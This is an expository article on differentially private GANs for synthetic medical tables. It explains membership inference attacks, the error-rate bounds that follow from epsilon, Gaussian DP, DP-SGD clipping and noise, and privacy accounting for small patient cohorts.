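# Differentially private GANs and membership leakage in tabular medical data: what empirical attacks show

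## Patient tables, GANs and membership leakage

Synthetic patient data are artificial records that a model generates after training on real ones. A hospital trains the model on its own patient table, then gives researchers the artificial rows instead of the originals. One widely used model is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. Developers add it to GANs because ordinary training sets no such limit.

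Health agencies already release synthetic patient tables. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* lists the US National COVID Cohort Collaborative, NHS England's emergency-department data and the Dutch cancer registry among the sources, and describes a general assumption that synthetic data carry little risk of disclosing anyone's identity. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide for practitioners, call the belief that synthetic data is private by nature a common and dangerous misconception. The belief seems plausible because a synthetic row belongs to no real person, and because the older method of removing identifiers looks poor by comparison. US health privacy law (HIPAA) has hospitals remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, but Giuffrè and Shung (2023), in *Harnessing the power of synthetic data in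 healthcare*, point out that many of the remaining fields can identify people too.

### Membership as the secret

Suppose a clinic that treats only people with HIV trains a GAN on the records of its 2,000 patients and publishes 2,000 synthetic rows with ages, postcodes, admission dates, drugs and laboratory values. An acquaintance of one patient knows the man's age, postcode and the weeks he spent in hospital last spring. None of the published rows describes the patient. But if the acquaintance can work out from them that the patient's record was in the training data, the acquaintance learns that he has HIV, because everyone in the training data does.

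A similar leak has happened without a GAN. In 2016 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined an NHS trust £180,000 after its Soho clinic, 56 Dean Street, emailed a newsletter to users of its HIV service with every address visible. The ICO's *London NHS trust fined for HIV newsletter data breach* (2016) reports that 730 of the 781 addresses contained a full name and that people recognised others on the list. A few recipients did not have HIV, so being on the list was strong evidence of HIV but not quite proof. US federal regulations on addiction treatment treat even a patient's presence at a treatment facility as confidential. Under the eCFR's *Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards*, a facility publicly known to treat only substance use disorders may acknowledge that a named person is a patient there only with the person's written consent or a court order.

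Membership leakage is information in a released model or synthetic table that helps someone tell whether a given patient's record was in the training data. A membership inference attack tries to determine this for a chosen record, called the target record. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* distinguishes membership inference from attribute inference, in which the attacker uses the synthetic rows to guess an unknown fact about someone. For a table of HIV clinic patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data also reveals their HIV status.

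### What a patient table contains

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, trained GANs on records from two American medical centres. The University of Washington table has 2,665 columns for 188,743 patients. The Vanderbilt table has 2,592 columns for 20,499 patients, or about eight patients per column. Nearly all the columns are yes-or-no codes for diagnoses, procedures or drugs, and the Vanderbilt table also has a few measurements such as blood pressure, pulse and body mass index. The median Washington patient has 30 of the 2,662 codes.

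What membership reveals depends on how patients were selected for the table. Membership in the Washington data reveals only that a patient visited a large health system at some point in twelve years, whereas membership in the Vanderbilt data reveals that they tested positive for COVID-19.

Tables are hard for GANs to model. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, a GAN design for tables with mixed column types. In its eight non-medical test datasets, one value filled more than 90% of the rows in 636 of 1,048 categorical columns, and 57 of 123 continuous columns had more than one peak. Columns of medical codes are probably even more imbalanced, because each patient has only a few of the codes. In a table with thousands of columns, a patient who is ordinary in most respects can easily be the only one with a particular drug, the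 oldest, or the one with the highest costs.

Such patients are exposed because they move the statistics more than others. Suppose 999 patients have average hospital charges of $20,000. Adding one with charges of $30,000 raises the average by $10, which is less than the ordinary variation between samples. Adding one with charges of $2 million raises it by $1,980, almost a tenth. A generator that reproduces the average will reproduce that shift too. The shift is larger in smaller tables, and the table for a clinic that treats a single rare condition may have fewer patients than columns.

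### How a GAN learns from the table

Software first converts each row to numbers, using a 0 or 1 for each possible category and a rescaled value for each measurement. Training then repeats a short cycle many times.

1. The generator takes a batch of random numbers, the latent code, and turns them into synthetic rows.
2. The discriminator receives those rows together with a batch of real ones and gives each row a score for how real it looks.
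3. The training algorithm works out how each of the discriminator's weights should change so that real rows score higher and synthetic rows lower. This set of changes is the gradient, and the algorithm moves the weights a small step along it.
4. The algorithm does the same for the generator, changing its weights so that its rows score higher. It computes this gradient by working backwards through the discriminator.

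Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, write the contest as a single formula:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real row, z is a latent code, G(z) is the synthetic row that the generator makes from it, D is the discriminator's score between 0 and 1, and E means the average. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase the sum and the generator's weights to decrease it. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator is called the critic and its score is not a probability, but the training cycle is the same. After training, the developer normally discards the discriminator and keeps the generator, which can produce any number of rows.

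Only the discriminator receives real rows. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why a GAN is easier to make differentially private than a variational autoencoder, which computes its training error directly on real rows. Limiting what the discriminator takes from each patient also limits what reaches the generator. The usual methods are DP-SGD, which adds noise to the discriminator's gradients, and PATE-GAN, which uses noisy votes from several discriminators.

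An ordinary generator can learn about individual patients. During training, all its information about them comes through the discriminator, which is trained on the real rows, and a discriminator that has memorised a patient will push the generator towards that patient's values. CTGAN also takes information directly from the real table before training, when it fits a set of bell curves to every continuous column. During training it picks a column at random and then a category from that column, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. If 10 of 1,000 patients have some diagnosis, CTGAN selects that diagnosis about 25% of the time when it picks the column, instead of 1%. The ten patients then supply a quarter of the real rows for those rounds. This sampling improves the quality of the synthetic data. On a dataset of credit card fraud, where fraud cases are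 very rare, Xu and colleagues found that classifiers scored zero on the F1 measure without it. It also means that the rarest patients are used most often per person in training.

### A trace without a copy

Suppose the man at the clinic is 94 and the next oldest patient is 71. Many table GANs rescale each column to the range between its smallest and largest value, so they cannot generate an age above the highest in the training data. If the man is in the table, the synthetic rows may include people aged 83 and 88, with other postcodes and other drugs, and nobody could match any of them to him. Without him, no synthetic patient could be older than 71. An acquaintance who has a fair idea of the usual ages at such a clinic could therefore infer from the highest synthetic age that he was probably in the training data.

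A rare category can leak membership in the same way. If only one patient in the table has a particular diagnosis, the generator can output it only because of that patient. The diagnosis can appear in synthetic rows that don't resemble any real patient.

Fainter traces are spread across the averages, counts and correlations of many columns, and an attacker needs a program to find them. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, built one that learns from generators trained with and without the target record. They argue that earlier privacy studies underestimated the risk because they only tested how similar synthetic rows were to real ones. The example of the 94-year-old supports this, since a similarity test would find nothing there.

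### What the attacker holds

Stadler and colleagues use a game to test whether an attacker can tell if a known person's record was in the training data. The attacker names a target record. A second player, who represents the hospital, draws the other records from the population and flips a coin to decide whether to add the target or a random person. The second player then trains a generator on this table and gives the attacker a synthetic table, from which the attacker guesses whether the target was included. The attacker's advantage over many rounds is the true positive rate (how often he says "in" when the target was included) minus the false positive rate (how often he says "in" when it wasn't). Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 on average, and perfect knowledge gives 1.

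One membership inference experiment used Texas hospital data, with 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records per round and no differential privacy. The attacker's advantage was close to zero for five randomly chosen patients. The experiment also targeted five outliers, patients with very high charges or unusually severe illness. For four of them, an attack using simple summary statistics had an average advantage above 0.2 across three kinds of generator. CTGAN almost completely exposed one outlier, with an advantage above 0.995, which an average over all patients would have hidden.

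The result also depends on the attacker's access. A black-box attacker sees only the synthetic table, while a white-box attacker also sees the trained model. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels: the generated rows alone; the rows with the latent code behind each; the generator with its weights; and the whole GAN including the discriminator, which an outsider gets only if the developers publish everything. Other papers use these terms differently. In *LOGAN* (2017), an early study of these attacks, white-box access means access to the discriminator. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) uses "partial black-box" for an attacker with a reference dataset of similar people, while Chen and colleagues use it for one who knows the latent codes. Stadler and colleagues call their attack black-box although their attacker has 10,000 records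 from the same population and knows the training algorithm, whereas *LOGAN*'s black-box attacker has no side information. Two black-box results may therefore not be comparable.

The 2026 paper omits white-box attacks on the grounds that attackers seldom have such access and hospitals can easily deny it. That is fair for a hospital that publishes synthetic data but keeps the model private. It is less convincing for research groups, which commonly publish their generators and code, as Chen and colleagues note. *LOGAN* also considers attackers who gain access to the model through a data breach.

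### The formal guarantee

Differential privacy avoids having to guess what the attacker knows. It is a property of the procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the synthetic rows. Write M for the whole random process that turns a patient table into whatever the hospital releases. Write T for a table and T′ for a neighbouring table, one that differs from T in a single record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

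Pr[M(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability that the release falls in any given set of outputs is at most e^ε times the probability with one record changed, plus δ. This bound applies in both directions, so it also limits what the release can reveal about a patient's absence. A smaller epsilon (ε) is stricter, and if ε and δ were both zero, the output could not depend on the patients at all. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong.

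This condition is hard to meet for the 94-year-old. Let S be the set of all synthetic tables that include someone over 80. If training produces such a table in 60% of runs with his record and never without it, the condition becomes 0.6 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.6 whatever the value of ε.

Delta is an allowance for exceeding the ε bound. It has to be small because a hospital with n patients could publish the full record of one patient, picked at random, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues say that practitioners often set δ below 1/n and give 1/n^1.1 as an example, which for Vanderbilt's 20,499 patients is about 1 in 55,000.

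The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what a paper means by "neighbouring" tables. Some papers mean that one table has one more record than the other, and some mean that one record replaces another. Replacing a record amounts to a removal and an addition, so a guarantee of ε = 1 in the first sense is only about ε = 2 in the second. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a table has one row per admission and the guarantee covers one row, a patient with five admissions gets roughly ε = 5 instead of the stated 1, and a larger δ. The patients with the most admissions, who get the weakest protection, are often the sickest. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by using one record per patient.

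The guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record in the table, so the acquaintance's knowledge of ages and dates doesn't weaken it. He can still learn from general patterns, though. If the synthetic rows show that people on a certain drug nearly always have a certain disease, he can infer that anyone he knows to be on the drug probably has the disease, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

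The post-processing property also makes DP practical for synthetic data. Any computation on the output of a DP algorithm keeps the same guarantee, as long as it does not use the real data again. If a hospital trains a generator with DP, it can draw a million rows from it, and researchers can fit any model to those rows without further privacy loss. But it is easy to use the real data again when choosing which synthetic data to release. Yan and colleagues trained each model five times and kept the three synthetic datasets whose column frequencies best matched the real ones. That is sensible in a benchmark, but if a hospital chose its release this way, the ε from training would not cover the choice.

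Anyone who trains such a model, or has to decide whether to trust one, therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the code provides the stated guarantee. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, identifies "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Stadler and colleagues ran into one with existing programs for PATE-GAN and another DP method, which left two of the five Texas outliers with almost no protection despite a stated ε of 0.1. The second is whether a guarantee that does hold limits real attacks enough to matter. With a large ε, the acquaintance may still be able to become nearly sure, even if the proof is correct. If his attack fails, the reason could be the noise or a poor choice of attack.

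## What a privacy budget promises against an attacker

An attacker studies a clinic's synthetic table and guesses whether a patient's record was in the training data. His false positive rate, α, is how often he guesses "in" when the record was out, and his false negative rate, β, is how often he guesses "out" when it was in. The attack is therefore a statistical test. The parameter ε, which many papers call the privacy budget, limits how well any such test can perform, whatever computing power the attacker has.

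### From epsilon to error rates

The limit follows from using the definition of DP twice. Let S be the set of all synthetic tables that would lead the acquaintance to guess "in". Let T be the patient table with the man's record and T′ the table without it. The probability that the release from T falls in S is the true positive rate, 1 − β. The probability that the release from T′ falls in S is α. Putting both into the definition gives

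1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ, or e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ

The definition also allows T and T′ to change places. Doing that, and taking the tables that would lead him to guess "out", gives the mirror image:

α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ

Unless ε is large, the attacker cannot make both kinds of error rare. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) also proved the converse in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. If every test on every pair of neighbouring tables obeys the two inequalities, the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. The guarantee on error rates is therefore equivalent to the one on output probabilities.

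Adding the two inequalities gives (1 + e^ε)(α + β) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The attacker's advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 1 − α − β, and so

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues published this bound in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020). Many papers still use an older bound, e^ε − 1, which Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues proved for δ = 0 in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). Their proof shows, in effect, that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) times the false negative rate, then replaces that rate with its maximum, 1. No attack can reach the resulting bound, because an attacker with a false negative rate of 1 misses every member and so has no advantage. Above ε = 0.69 the older bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer limits the attacker.

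The table gives the ceilings for δ = 0. Accuracy is for a game in which the record is in the training data half the time. The last column is for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the target is a member.

| ε | Best advantage | Older bound, e^ε − 1 | Best accuracy | Best true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 1.1% |
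| 1 | 0.462 | no limit | 0.731 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.964 | no limit | 0.982 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | no limit | 0.99995 | 0.99996 | 99.6% |
| 50 | almost 1 | no limit | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 100% |

The attacker's accuracy is half of one plus the advantage. At a false positive rate of α, the true positive rate is at most the smaller of e^ε α and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − α), with one limit from each differential privacy inequality. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that a record was in the training data equal the odds before seeing the release, multiplied by the ratio of the release's probability with the record to its probability without it. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, so odds of 1 to 99 can become at most 2.7 to 99 at ε = 1 and 55 to 99 at ε = 4.

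Accuracy at even odds is the easiest column to quote and probably the least useful, because an acquaintance seldom starts at even odds. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 people are in the clinic's table. At ε = 4, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can find up to 55 of the patients but also accuses 99 people who are not in the table. At ε = 1, he finds at most three, with the same 99 false accusations. For the 55 patients, ε = 4 is poor protection, though the false accusations give each of them some deniability.

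The limit on the attacker's belief holds only when δ = 0, which training with Gaussian noise cannot achieve. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that when δ is positive, a rare enough output can raise that belief without limit, so any bound on it has to allow some chance of failure. In the extreme case, a hospital publishes the full record of one random patient out of n. The attacker's advantage is at most 1/n because any given patient's record stays hidden in most runs, but the patient whose record is published has no protection.

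### Why Gaussian noise does better than the formula

Some algorithms reach these ceilings exactly. For example, a clinic could publish a single word about the man, "in" or "out", that is true with probability 0.731. Either word is e times as likely to be published when it is true as when it is false, so the release satisfies ε = 1, and believing it makes the acquaintance right 73.1% of the time. The general formula has to cover algorithms like this one, but training a GAN with Gaussian noise has a milder worst case.

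Suppose instead that the clinic publishes the number of its patients over 80, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The man's record raises the count by one. An acquaintance who knows everyone else's age sees the published number and has to decide which of two bell curves it came from, with centres one standard deviation apart. He does best by choosing a threshold and guessing "in" above it. With the threshold halfway between the centres, he is right 69% of the time whether or not the man's record is included, an advantage of 0.38. At δ = 0.00001 this release has an ε of a little over 4, and the general formula's upper bound on the advantage is then more than 0.96.

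Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, turned the two bell curves into a definition. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling its outputs on neighbouring tables apart is at least as hard as telling a single draw from a bell curve centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. The lowest false negative rate at a given α is then

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

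where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a published number with Gaussian noise, μ is the most that one record can move the number divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

The gap between this curve and the general formula arises because a single pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm incompletely. Gaussian noise with μ = 2 satisfies both ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0 at δ = 0.683. The formula gives an upper bound on the advantage of 0.9999 for the first pair and 0.683 for the second, which is the true maximum for this noise. Papers report only the pair with the small δ.

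Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, want researchers to report μ for this reason. They give μ for common values of ε. The ceilings for δ = 0.00001 follow from these values, and μ for ε = 50 comes from the same conversion.

| ε | μ | Best advantage: general formula | Best advantage: Gaussian noise | Best true positive rate at 1% false positives: general formula | The same: Gaussian noise |
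|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | almost 1 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 6.7 | almost 1 | 0.999 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

At ε = 4, an attacker who accuses 99 outsiders in the town with 100 patients now finds at most eight patients, where the general formula allowed 55. Reporting μ also makes guarantees comparable. Gomez and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, although comparing only the epsilons would suggest the opposite.

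These figures are exact for a single release with Gaussian noise. DP-SGD takes thousands of noisy steps, each on a random batch of records, and its curve is only close to Gaussian. Dong and colleagues proved that the privacy loss from many small steps approaches the Gaussian form, much as sums of random numbers approach a bell curve. Gomez and colleagues checked how close it gets. For an image classifier trained in 2,000 steps to ε = 8, the full calculation limits an attacker with 10% false positives to a true positive rate of 61%, whereas the single pair (ε, δ) would allow more than 99.9%. By their rule of thumb, the best Gaussian curve overstates the attacker's maximum advantage by no more than two percentage points if training uses at least 400 steps and a noise multiplier (the noise's standard deviation divided by the most that one record can contribute) of at least 2. A model trained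 with less noise needs its own calculation.

PATE-GAN benefits less from this. It is built on the PATE framework, and Gomez and colleagues list PATE's noisy voting among the mechanisms with no known general Gaussian curve. An algorithm known only to satisfy a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero may have no finite μ. Someone judging a release from one published ε, with no description of the noise used, has to use the general formula.

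### What the promise leaves out

These ceilings all apply to one record, but a patient can have several. Texas's public hospital data, for example, has a row for every inpatient stay. For k records, the general result replaces ε with kε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε). With five stays at ε = 1, δ grows 86-fold and the attacker's best accuracy rises from 0.73 to 0.99. The guarantee again weakens less with Gaussian noise, because μ grows in proportion to the number of records, as Dong and colleagues proved. A μ of 0.27 becomes 1.35, and the maximum advantage rises from 0.11 to 0.50. A hospital that cannot merge a patient's rows into one record can limit the number of rows per patient and state the guarantee for that number.

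The ceiling on an attacker's advantage also depends on the game. In Stadler and colleagues' game, a random person takes the target's place when the target is left out, so one record is replaced with another. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a record, replacement doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. For ε = 1, this raises the ceiling from 0.46 to 0.76. An attack with an advantage of 0.6 in a replacement game would therefore be compatible with such a guarantee at ε = 1, even though it exceeds 0.46.

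Even specialists have confused the guarantee for replacing a record with the one for adding or removing a record. Humphries and colleagues state that DP-SGD guarantees the replacement version, while Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, report that most software libraries, including Opacus, compute ε for adding or removing a record. Pradhan and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image classifier 2,500 times, half the time with one chosen record and half with a substitute built to push the model in the opposite direction, and then attacked the resulting models. The leakage exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record but stayed close to the larger ε they calculated for replacement. Doubling the add-or-remove ε gives a safe upper limit for replacement, and a direct calculation usually gives a smaller one.

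When a patient's membership is already known, the replacement version of differential privacy is the one that matters. If everyone knows that the man attends the clinic, he still has his viral load to hide, so the question is how much the release would change if his record held a different value.

DP doesn't try to hide facts that follow from patterns in the population. Yeom and colleagues' measure of attribute inference therefore counts only how much better the attacker guesses a hidden value for people in the training data than for people outside it. An attacker who does equally well on both groups has learned something about the disease, and no patient is worse off for having been in the training data.

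However, an attacker can sometimes infer membership itself from a pattern. Humphries and colleagues trained classifiers on heart patients from one of four hospitals and used an attack to tell those patients from patients at the other three. The attack did much better than it did when they first shuffled the four hospitals' patients together. In a harsher test, they split census records into two dissimilar clusters and trained on one. At ε = 1 and above, the attack had a nearly perfect advantage, far over the ceiling of 0.46. They stress that DP had not failed, because it compares two tables that differ in one record. Here the members differed from the non-members as a group, so the attack could succeed by recognising the type of person in the training data. The acquaintance can do the same if the synthetic rows all look like men from one neighbourhood and the man he has in mind lives there.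 Anyone who tests a guarantee has to draw the non-members from the same population as the members, or the results will show a violation that isn't there.

### What an attack can and cannot disprove

Once the unit and the game match the guarantee, an attack can test the code. The limit on the attacker's advantage is a theorem, so an attack that exceeds it by more than chance can explain shows that the program does not satisfy the claimed (ε, δ). Stadler and colleagues applied this test to the two Texas outliers left exposed at ε = 0.1. The attacker's advantage was above 0.9, against a limit of 0.105 from Yeom and colleagues' bound. The tighter formula gives a limit of 0.05, or 0.10 if ε is doubled to allow for the replacement game Stadler and colleagues used. When they examined the programs, they found the leak.

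An attack that stays below the ceiling does not show that the guarantee holds. An audit's confidence level limits how often it flags a correct program, but not how often it misses a broken one. That depends on the strength of the attack, and an attack that guesses at random would pass even a broken program. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* when they write that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies it. They acknowledge the problem in the same survey when they warn that audits without tight estimates are largely ineffective at finding bugs in complex algorithms.

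In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) attacked MST, a statistical generator of synthetic tables that is not a GAN, with a claimed ε of 4. From the attacks' error rates they computed the empirical epsilon, the smallest ε consistent with the attacks' success. It was 0.00 for attacks with access to only the synthetic table and 3.10 for attacks that also had access to the trained model. A hospital that ran only the first kind would have concluded that the release leaked nothing, although the model behind it leaked nearly as much as the guarantee allowed.

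Because of post-processing, the ceiling applies to both kinds of attacker. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, observe that commercial products, which used to deliver a single table, increasingly let customers query the model itself as often as they like. An empirical result from one published table is weak evidence about leakage under unlimited querying, but a valid ε still holds, with the same value.

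At a large ε, the test can no longer show that a program violates its privacy claim. Humphries and colleagues conclude that ε of 10 or more gives no worst-case protection against membership inference. At ε = 10, the general formula rules out only an advantage above 0.9999, so a program could expose nearly every patient and still be consistent with its claim. Gaussian noise lowers the limit to 0.68, which gives some protection, but by ε = 50 that protection is gone too. The general formula therefore does not justify Ponomareva and colleagues' label of "reasonable" for ε below 10 at the upper end of that range.

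Published attacks on models with such epsilons often fail, but the guarantee may not be the reason. Suppose an attack on a GAN trained with Gaussian noise to ε = 10 has an AUC of 0.52. (The AUC scores an attack over all its possible thresholds; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) At μ = 2, the guarantee allows an AUC as high as 0.92, so it does not explain why this attack reached only 0.52. The attack may be weak, the targets may be ordinary, or the generator may have learned too little from the table to reveal who was in it. One way to find out is to train the same GAN without noise and attack it again. If the attack still fails, the noise was not what stopped it.

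## How noise and clipping enter GAN training

Only the discriminator processes real patient records, so most private GANs add noise when updating it. They usually do this with DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed for ordinary neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Xie, Lin and colleagues applied DP-SGD to GANs in 2018 and called the result DPGAN.

### One update of the discriminator

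DP-SGD breaks the update into six steps.

1. The software draws a batch by including each patient independently with probability q, the sampling rate. With 50,000 patients and q = 0.01, a batch has 500 patients on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every patient in the batch. If the discriminator has 100,000 weights, each gradient is a list of 100,000 numbers.
3. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the length exceeds the clipping norm C, it scales the whole gradient down to length C. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
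4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. To every entry of the sum, it adds an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the weights along it.

Step 2 takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs each patient's gradient, not just the batch's average. Clipping only the average would take less computation but wouldn't protect individual patients. Suppose 499 patients have gradients of length 0.5 and one patient, with hospital charges of $2 million, has a gradient of length 40. The average has a length of at most 0.58, so clipping it at C = 1 changes nothing. The outlier still moves the sum by 40, which is too much for noise with a standard deviation of 1 to hide. Clipping each gradient before summing reduces the outlier's contribution to a length of 1.

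After this clipping, adding or removing any patient moves the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so an attacker who sees one noisy sum and knows everyone else in the batch has to tell apart two normal distributions whose means are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, whatever the value of C. *Lap2* (2026) likewise notes that the choice of C does not affect ε in the privacy accounting, because DP-SGD scales the noise by C afterwards.

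If the clipping threshold C is too small, the clipped gradients can average out to a misleading direction. If it is too large, training adds more noise without gaining signal. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Since that median depends on patient data, a developer should measure it on public data or count the measurement against the privacy budget.

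### Why the generator needs no noise

The generator's update uses random latent codes, the synthetic rows made from them, and the discriminator's weights. Only the weights depend on patients, and DP-SGD has already added noise to every update to them. The discriminator's privacy guarantee therefore also covers the generator, by post-processing, so Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) train the generator of their private CTGAN in the ordinary way in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*. A research group can publish the whole GAN without weakening the guarantee.

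A developer can also add the noise between the two networks, as in GS-WGAN, a design that Nieminen, Pahikkala and Airola (2023) adapted to patient tables in *Empirical evaluation of amplifying privacy by subsampling for GANs*. For each synthetic row, a discriminator gives the generator the direction in which the row's values should change to score higher. The software clips this signal and adds noise to it before it reaches the generator, but the discriminators train without noise. Nieminen and colleagues split a table of 70,000 people into between 250 and 1,500 parts, with one discriminator for each part, and each generator update uses one discriminator at random. With 1,000 parts, each discriminator trains on only 70 people and may memorise all of them. The hospital must keep the discriminators secret because the privacy guarantee covers only the generator and its output.

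### From noise to epsilon

A single noisy update reveals little about a patient, but training uses thousands of updates, and the leakage adds up. Sampling batches at random reduces the privacy loss from each update, because a patient is in a given batch only with probability q and the attacker doesn't know which batches include that patient.

Abadi and colleagues add up the cost with a method they call the moments accountant. For any noisy gradient, the privacy loss is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that gradient is with the patient's record, divided by how probable it is without. The noise makes this loss random. The accountant tracks its moments, which are the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss) for a range of whole numbers λ. The moments of successive steps simply add up, and for each λ the total gives a valid guarantee:

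ε = (total moment + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The accountant reports the smallest ε that any λ gives. For one step of DP-SGD, the moment is at most about

q² λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q) σ²)

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the moment of one step at λ = 14 is about 0.0013, which adds up to 13.3 over 10,000 steps. Adding ln(1/δ), which is 11.5, and dividing by 14 gives ε = 1.77. Abadi and colleagues compute the moments numerically instead of using this bound and get 1.26. An older composition theorem, which does not use the shape of the noise, gives 9.34. The training run and its actual protection are the same in all three calculations, and the lower values come from tighter proofs.

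Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, from 1.26 to 2.55. Generally, ε grows in proportion to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps, until it becomes large. Many newer programs use a Rényi accountant, which tracks the same moments in another form. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes both. With either accountant, the calculated ε is valid only if the program samples records as the calculation assumes. Abadi and colleagues assume independent draws in their analysis, but acknowledge that programs usually shuffle the records and cut them into fixed-size batches for efficiency.

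### What the noise does to a small cohort

Each random number in step 5 is about σC in size, and there is one for every weight. With 100,000 weights and σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about √100,000 × C, or 316C. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to 0.63C for a batch of 500 and 4.9C for a batch of 64. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C, which it reaches only if every patient's gradient points in the same direction.

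The batch size also connects the noise to the number of patients. The values in the table come from applying the moments accountant to 2,000 steps with δ = 0.00001.

| Patients | Average batch | q | σ | ε | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.63C |
| 50,000 | 64 | 0.0013 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.9C |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 1 | several hundred | 0.63C |
| 1,000 | 64 | 0.064 | 1 | 25 | 4.9C |
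| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 | 32C |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 35 | 3.3 | 22C |

A large hospital can have an ε of 3.3 and noise shorter than the longest possible signal. If a clinic with 1,000 patients uses the same batch size and σ, the noise is just as short, but each patient is in half of all batches, so the guarantee is worthless. To bring ε back to 3.3, the clinic can use batches of ten or raise σ to about 35, but either change makes the noise at least 20 times as long as the longest possible signal.

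Training can still make progress when the noise vector is longer than the signal. The noise is spread over 100,000 directions, so it is small in each one (0.002C at a batch size of 500), and it tends to cancel over many steps while a consistent signal adds up. But the privacy budget allows fewer steps on a smaller cohort, and a wider table increases the total noise because the critic needs more weights. A critic with two layers of 256 units, the size that CTGAN uses, has about 100,000 weights if each row has 133 inputs. With the 2,592 columns of the Vanderbilt table it has about 730,000, and the length of the noise vector at batch size 500 grows from 0.63C to 1.7C.

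Medical studies often have to use small datasets. *Improving Correlation Capture in Generating Imbalanced Data using Differentially Private Conditional GANs* (2022) introduced DP-CGANS and applied it, with a batch size of 500, to a diabetes table of 2,257 people and a lung cancer table of 365. The sampling rate q is about 0.22 for the diabetes table. For the lung cancer table, the batch is larger than the whole cohort, so sampling adds no privacy protection.

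### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

Wasserstein GANs use clipping for a different purpose. Their training is sound only if the critic's score never changes faster than the row it scores. The original version enforced this with weight clipping, which resets any weight outside a small interval, typically −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the interval after each update. This happens after the patients' data have already changed the weights, and it adds no noise, so a critic whose weights are all tiny can still depend on a single patient.

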